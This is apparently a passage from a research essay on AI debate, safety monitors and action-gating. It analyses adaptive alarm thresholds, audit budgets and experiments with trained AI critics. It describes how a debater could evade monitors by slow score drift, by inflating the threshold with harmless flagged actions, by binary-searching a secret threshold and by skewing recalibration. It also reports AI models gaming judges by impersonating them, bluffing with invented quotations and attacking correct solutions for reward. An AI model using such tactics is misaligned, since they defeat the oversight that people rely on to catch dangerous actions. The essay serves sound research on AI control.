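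One response is to let the threshold adjust automatically. In the method that Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses, the threshold q moves after every case:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + η(e(t) − α).

Here e(t) is 1 if the detector raised a flag and 0 if it didn't, and η sets how fast the threshold moves. The update doesn't depend on whether a flag was correct, so nobody has to check. With α at 10% and η at 0.05, each flag raises the threshold by 0.045 and each unflagged case lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one case in ten is flagged, so the flag rate returns to 10% as long as the scores don't keep rising.

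The method can also raise its threshold in response to real danger. If scores suddenly rise by 4 standard deviations and stay there, the detector raises 80 extra flags before the threshold catches up. A slow rise may cause no noticeable burst of flags. In one of Atarmla's simulations, scores gradually rose by 8 standard deviations while the flag rate never went above 14%. A rise of 0.0005 standard deviations per action would increase the flag rate only from 10% to 11%, but at 10,000 actions a day it would add up to 8 standard deviations in less than two days.

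A better detector can't fully solve this. Suppose it must tolerate harmless drift of up to v per step in either direction. If normal scores fall by v per step while a growing danger adds 2v, the total rises by v, which looks exactly like harmless drift. Atarmla proves that any detector that keeps its false-alarm rate within the set limit for all such drift can miss dangers that grow at up to twice the tolerated speed, however large they become. This is a worst case, but a debater who understands the detector can try to create it.

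A proposer could also move the threshold on purpose. With the settings above, 100 harmless actions that each get flagged would raise the threshold by 4.5 standard deviations, and a dangerous action submitted next would probably pass. An automatically adjusting threshold is therefore a poor choice when the people or systems being watched can influence the scores.

### Spending a small number of audits

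Audits check whether the detector was right, so they can reveal errors that a steady flag rate does not show. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) studies how to use audits when they are scarce. If a monitor audits a share b of cases and uses only past audit results to choose which case to audit next, it can take about 1/b extra cases to notice that a model's error rate has risen. At an audit rate of 1%, that is a delay of about 100 cases, on top of the time needed to gather evidence.

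The monitor can avoid most of this wait if it starts auditing heavily whenever the inputs look different. Cao tested the idea on a model trained on Californian census data to predict income. At a 1% audit rate, the monitor detected harmful changes after about 1,000–2,000 cases, while the best monitor that relied on audit history took about three and a half times as long. The advantage grew when audits were scarcer.

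But inputs can also change without raising the error rate. The model's error rate rose from 17.1% in California to 27.8% in South Dakota, but fell to 14.9% in Washington, DC, where the inputs had changed by a comparable amount. The monitor still flagged 99.8% of the DC cases for audit. In the invented deployment, a harmless change like this would raise the number of audits from 100 a day to nearly 10,000. A debater could cause this increase deliberately by writing harmless proposals in an unfamiliar style.

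Watching the inputs also fails when errors increase but the inputs stay the same. In all 500 runs of one such test, with an audit rate of 0.2%, the input-triggered monitor raised no alarm within 200,000 cases. A monitor that relied on audit history failed in only two runs, and Cao's combined monitor, which uses both methods, failed in 49. For a judge, the combined monitor with a daily cap on audits seems the most sensible choice, although the cap would bring back some of the delay.

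These methods are better at tracking false alarms than misses. The error rates in Cao's census tests were 15% or more. If one action in 10,000 were catastrophic and the judge audited 100 random actions a day, it would find a catastrophic one about once every 100 days.

### When debaters learn the threshold

All these guarantees assume that future safe cases resemble the ones used for calibration, but debaters have a reason to make them differ. Suppose a detector scores the evidence in each flag, and the judge holds a debate only if the score is above a threshold that 1% of past false flags exceeded. A challenger that flags 10,000 safe cases a day then gets about 100 debates. But it may learn that naming a file and quoting a log entry raises the score, and start doing both in every flag. If half of its false flags then pass, the judge has to hold 5,000 debates a day, even though the threshold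 was correct when the developers set it.

This is strategic drift, and it is worse than ordinary drift because the cases change in whatever direction hurts the judge. Proposers can also cause it by adjusting a dangerous plan until its score falls just below the threshold. A debater that can control its score and see whether the detector reacts can find the threshold quickly. Each try halves the range, so on a scale from 0 to 1, ten tries locate the threshold to within 0.001. Keeping the threshold secret therefore helps only if the judge also limits the number of tries.

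Planted test cases can show when the threshold has stopped working. Suppose developers add 50 actions they know to be safe to each day's proposals and investigate if four or more attract flags that pass the threshold. If the false-alarm rate is still 1%, they will investigate by chance about once every 600 days. If it has risen to 10%, they have a 75% chance of noticing on the first day. Planted dangerous actions, which the system must never carry out, can reveal a rise in misses in the same way.

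The most useful safe test cases look almost dangerous. Pramod and colleagues made "refusal twins" by copying harmful transcripts up to a certain point and then having the agent refuse to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28–48% of the twins with most of the models tested, far above the 10% false-alarm budget that the developers had set using ordinary safe transcripts. For a debate, developers could make a twin of an update with a back door by removing the harmful line. A challenger that flags both versions is probably reacting to something other than the back door. As with other planted tests, a capable debater may learn to recognise the twins, so developers should build them from recent real proposals and replace them often.

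Once the tests show a problem, the developers have to recalibrate. Bista and colleagues recommend that after any change to the detector, developers freeze the new version, then collect fresh safe cases, score them, and only then set the threshold. Developers should follow the same procedure when the debaters change, using safe cases that the current debaters have argued about. Before deployment, they can also prepare for such changes by letting the debaters train against the detector and recalibrating after each round. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes a similar loop for catching AI agents that secretly cooperate. To limit expense, the loop uses freely available models for most rounds and the most advanced ones only for spot checks.

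Debaters can also exploit recalibration. A proposer who knows when developers are collecting safe cases can submit many harmless actions that look suspicious, which raises the new threshold. Developers can make this harder by choosing the collection days at random and limiting how many cases come from any one proposer. Before using the new threshold, they should also test it on the planted dangerous actions that the old one caught. If it misses many of them, the detector can no longer separate safe actions from dangerous ones within the false-alarm budget, and the developers have to accept more false alarms or build a better detector.

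## What experiments with AI debaters and critics show about false alarms

Most debate experiments are about answers rather than actions, so rejecting a correct answer stands in for blocking a safe action, and endorsing a wrong answer stands in for allowing a dangerous one. Some of the experiments reward one side for objecting, so they show how a challenger behaves when it is rewarded for raising objections.

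### A critic paid for every rejection

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to the flagging game, because the critic earns more whenever more of the judge's votes go against a solution, whether or not the solution is correct. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. Kenton and colleagues compared three arrangements:

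- **Judge only.** The generator writes a solution, and the judge votes on whether the final answer is right.
- **Critic.** The critic adds an objection of up to 50, 100 or 150 words before the judge votes.
- **Critic and rebuttal.** The generator can also reply to the objection.

This training did not use the correct answers, which served only to measure the results. A separate run rewarded the generator directly for correct answers, which gave an approximate upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

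With only a judge, the generator learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, such as a remark that the critic could find no flaws. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for the upper limit. The critic closed about 45% of the gap, but this was a gain of only about two percentage points. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

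Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, as its payoff would suggest. It learned to attack correct solutions even when one version of its instructions told it to confirm them. It sometimes pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also raised nitpicks, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

In the flagging game, a judge should ignore a challenger like this. Here the judge could still learn from the critic by checking each objection against the solution. In one transcript, the critic claims that a correct solution mishandles the case where a term is zero, and the judge works through the algebra and dismisses the objection. The judge's instructions also warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

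Nitpicks won some votes but rarely a majority, which is reassuring only if the judge votes several times. If a nitpick had a 25% chance of winning any one vote, a gate that relied on a single vote would block the correct solution a quarter of the time. Requiring at least five of eight votes to block it would reduce this to about 3%.

### How often the judge rejected correct solutions

Kenton and colleagues don't report this rate separately. They measure the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error. If the judge accepts a correct solutions and rejects b, and accepts c wrong solutions and rejects d, the coefficient is

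(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. It stayed stable for much longer with a critic than without one.

But two judges with the same coefficient can differ greatly in how well they decide what to block. Suppose each assesses 500 correct and 500 wrong solutions. The first rejects 20% of the correct solutions and accepts 5% of the wrong ones, while the second rejects 5% of the correct solutions and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Both have a coefficient of 0.76. At these error rates, the first judge would lose about 2,050 units a day in the invented deployment, and the second about 700. The coefficient could therefore stay stable while wrongful blocks increased, if misses fell at the same time.

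The transcripts help show when false alarms succeed. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable, and the generator was then nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with a critic and no reply.

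Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training continued. When the critic had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the generator could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed the rise in wrongful rejections but didn't stop it. The generator's accuracy rose throughout, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

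A lying critic does surprisingly little harm in training. When Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors and the judge often believed them, but the generator's accuracy improved about as much as usual. Correct solutions presumably still won more votes on average than wrong ones, which is enough to teach the generator. But a better average doesn't help when an individual action needs approval, because a false objection can still block it.

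In the same experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key in two ways. It learned fairly well when they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its votes too noisy to learn from. Either way, a challenger may recognise a danger and still fail to get the action blocked, even if nothing rewards it for lying.

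These results don't apply directly to claims of catastrophe. About a quarter of the solutions were wrong even at peak accuracy, while only one action in 10,000 is catastrophic in the invented deployment. The judge's instructions also covered only whether the answer was correct, and gave misses no more weight than false alarms.

### Earlier critics and invented flaws

Well before anyone trained AI critics in debates, researchers knew that such critics invent problems. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested models that criticise written summaries. As Elasky and colleagues recount, the critiques helped people find flaws, but such critics can hallucinate problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. A challenger may therefore get better at finding dangers while proposers' plans get harder to fault.

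OpenAI applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using a critic called CriticGPT. A critic that mentions every possible bug will find more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. Training alone made CriticGPT more conservative, so its objections were more often right but it missed more bugs. A search method applied after training lets developers choose the balance between missed and invented bugs without retraining the model, much as they can adjust a detector's alarm threshold.

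CriticGPT produced far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT did, but still many more than human reviewers. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than either model alone, and they balanced thoroughness against invented problems better than CriticGPT did alone at any setting. This supports having a person, or some other check, filter the challenger's objections before they reach the judge, at least for code that the person can read.

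Catastrophes are much rarer than bugs, so the share of a critic's objections that are right on buggy code is a poor guide to how often its warnings of danger would be right. To assess those warnings, researchers would have to measure how often the critic objects to programs without bugs.

### Debates with assigned sides

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, two people who had read a story each defended one of two answers to a question about it, and neither had the job of objecting. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Most of the debaters were students on New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the conversations with the adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges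 did no better with debate than with a single adviser.

An accuracy of 84% would not be enough for the gate in the invented deployment. If the judge were wrong about 16% of safe actions and 16% of dangerous ones, the deployment would lose about 1,760 units a day, compared with 1,000 if it allowed everything. A judge with equal error rates would need an accuracy of about 91% to do better than allowing everything. The judges gave probabilities, so the gate could use a threshold other than 50%. But their most certain judgments were overconfident, and a blocking threshold of 0.1% depends on those judgments.

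The scoring gave judges little reason to pursue small doubts. A judge who is 99.5% sure of an answer expects to lose only about 0.045 points from its remaining doubt. An extra round costs 0.05 points, so it isn't worthwhile even if it would settle the question. But if that remaining 0.5% were a chance of danger, it would be five times the blocking threshold. An experiment about catastrophes would have to reward judges for following up much smaller doubts.

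Michael and colleagues examined what caused the mistakes. In 46% of them, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate too early, either after one round or just after changing their mind. Either failure can lead to a wrongful block when the honest side is a proposer, or to a miss when it is a challenger. The experiment can't separate wrongful blocks from misses, because the debater defending the wrong answer was never calling for a block.

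Michael and colleagues dropped the original rule that a debater caught lying loses, but they highlighted genuine quotations from the story so that the judge could tell them from made-up ones. A similar check would have exposed the made-up quotations in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. The check doesn't require anyone to decide whether a debater lied on purpose, but it can't expose a false interpretation of a genuine quotation.

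Later work replaced the human debaters with trained models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes its result as the first in which training models to debate made judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt failed. The debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment again had no separate role for an objector.

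In 2024 a team led by Kenton tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, code, logic and images. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller than in the story experiments, and sometimes absent. One likely reason is that debaters in the story experiments could show the judge passages it hadn't read, whereas here the judge could already see everything. In one version, a debater chose its own answer and its opponent had to argue against it, right or wrong. Because the opponent always objected, only the content of its objection could help the judge.

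### Errors counted by type

Elasky and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately. They tested debates on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, using five pairs of models in which the debaters were stronger than the judge. The critic was free to agree with the proposed answer and had to say whether it did. They again compared debate with a single adviser, which this time chose its own answer.

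For three of the five pairs, the critic cut the judge's rate of endorsing wrong answers by 7.3–10 percentage points, while the judge's rate of rejecting correct answers stayed roughly the same. When critics made mistakes, they usually failed to object and seldom invented flaws. This is the best evidence that a critic can prevent misses without causing many false alarms.

The estimate of the false-alarm rate is still not precise enough for a gate. In the invented deployment, a 10-point fall in the miss rate would save 100 units a day, and a one-point rise in wrongful blocks would cancel that saving. The debaters solved about 60% of the logic puzzles, which leaves roughly 75 correct answers per pair. If the judge gave one verdict on each answer, changing a single verdict would move the false-alarm rate by more than a point.

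Elasky and colleagues gave the critics in this experiment instructions but didn't train them to win, so the critics also had nothing to gain from a rejection. The critic in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues also conceded often until training rewarded it for rejections. The low rate of invented flaws may therefore rise with training.

For the other two pairs, adding a critic hardly changed the judge's overall accuracy. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge largely stopped checking answers itself. With gpt-oss models, the judge had tested the answer itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was only an adviser, but in only 16–31% when there was a critic. It mostly summarised what the critic had said instead. A dishonest challenger could easily exploit a judge like this.

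Before anyone relies on a critic, Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether it spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge will check what it says. They also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts for the three successful pairs. A proposer may still need a right of reply to a flag, because the weakened judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues needed the reply to resist bluffs. Replies are probably most useful when the critic has a reason to mislead.

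### An experiment to test a veto rule

None of these experiments lets the judge block an action, and there seems to be no published test of a veto rule against a challenger that gains when actions are blocked. Newer forms of debate have the same limitation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, but on reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

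A suitable test could use software updates for a simulated company. The researchers would take 3,300 safe updates and add a fault to 300 of them that erases the company's records. In half the dangerous updates, the judge could see the fault by reading the right line. In the other half, the fault would run when someone enters a password that nobody in the debate knows. The challenger would also receive a private report that is alarming for every dangerous update and for 5% of the safe ones, the same error rates as the honest challenger in the invented deployment. The challenger could tell the judge about the report but couldn't prove what the report said.

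The odds of danger in this collection are about 1,000 times higher than in the deployment. The researchers can correct for this by counting a miss as equal to a wrongful block, instead of 1,000 times worse. The judge should then block an update when it is more likely dangerous than safe. An alarming report from an honest challenger raises the probability of danger to about 67%. That is twice the odds needed to block, the same ratio as for an honest flag in the deployment. The judge would know the mix of updates and the challenger's payoff.

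The researchers would train separate challengers under two reward schemes. The first subtracts a point for every wrong verdict, whether a false alarm or a missed danger, so it matches the judge's goal. The second adds a point for every block and subtracts nothing for a false alarm. Telling a challenger to be honest would not replace the first scheme, because training overrode that instruction in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Each challenger would train against each of four judging rules, with a proposer arguing for approval.

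The results should give two error rates, the share of safe updates that the judge blocks and the share of dangerous updates that it allows. For three of the rules, the theory already predicts both:

| Judge's rule | Challenger that shares the judge's aims | Challenger paid for blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore flags and allow everything | 0% blocked, 100% allowed | 0% blocked, 100% allowed |
| Veto rule | 5% blocked, 0% allowed | 100% blocked, 0% allowed |
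| Block only on evidence the judge can check | 0% blocked, 50% allowed | 0% blocked, 50% allowed |
| Hear a debate, then decide | Unknown | Unknown |

The predictions in the third row assume that the judge never accepts false evidence. A trained challenger would test that assumption. The result in the bottom right-hand cell would be the most useful, because it would show whether a judge who knows the challenger's motive can still learn from its flags or is swayed by confident claims about passwords and private reports.

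To compare the rules, the researchers can convert the two rates into a daily loss for the invented deployment:

daily loss = 9,999 × share of safe updates blocked + 1,000 × share of dangerous updates allowed.

If a debate blocked 2% of safe updates and allowed 20% of dangerous ones, the loss would be about 400 units, less than the 500 lost by demanding evidence. A wrongful-block rate of 5% measured on 3,000 safe updates would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, or 80 units a day. A miss rate of 10% measured on 300 dangerous updates would have a margin of about 3.4 points, or 34 units a day.

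The researchers should measure both rates on new updates throughout training, because a challenger may be honest at first and become deceptive later. They should also report how often the challenger raises a flag, because a judge that blocks few updates is resisting false alarms only if the challenger flags many. If the challenger flags few, the judge's resistance hasn't been tested yet.

A test like this would make stakes look safer than they are. Suppose the judge follows a veto rule but audits half of all flags, and a block is worth 1 point to the challenger. In the test, any stake between 1 and 5 points would stop false flags on updates with a reassuring report and keep the flags on those with an alarming one. In deployment, where an alarming report means only a 0.2% chance of danger, the stake would have to be between 1 and about 1.004 points to do the same. A realistic test of stakes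 would need to keep dangerous updates as rare as they are in real use, and would therefore need millions of updates to measure the misses.
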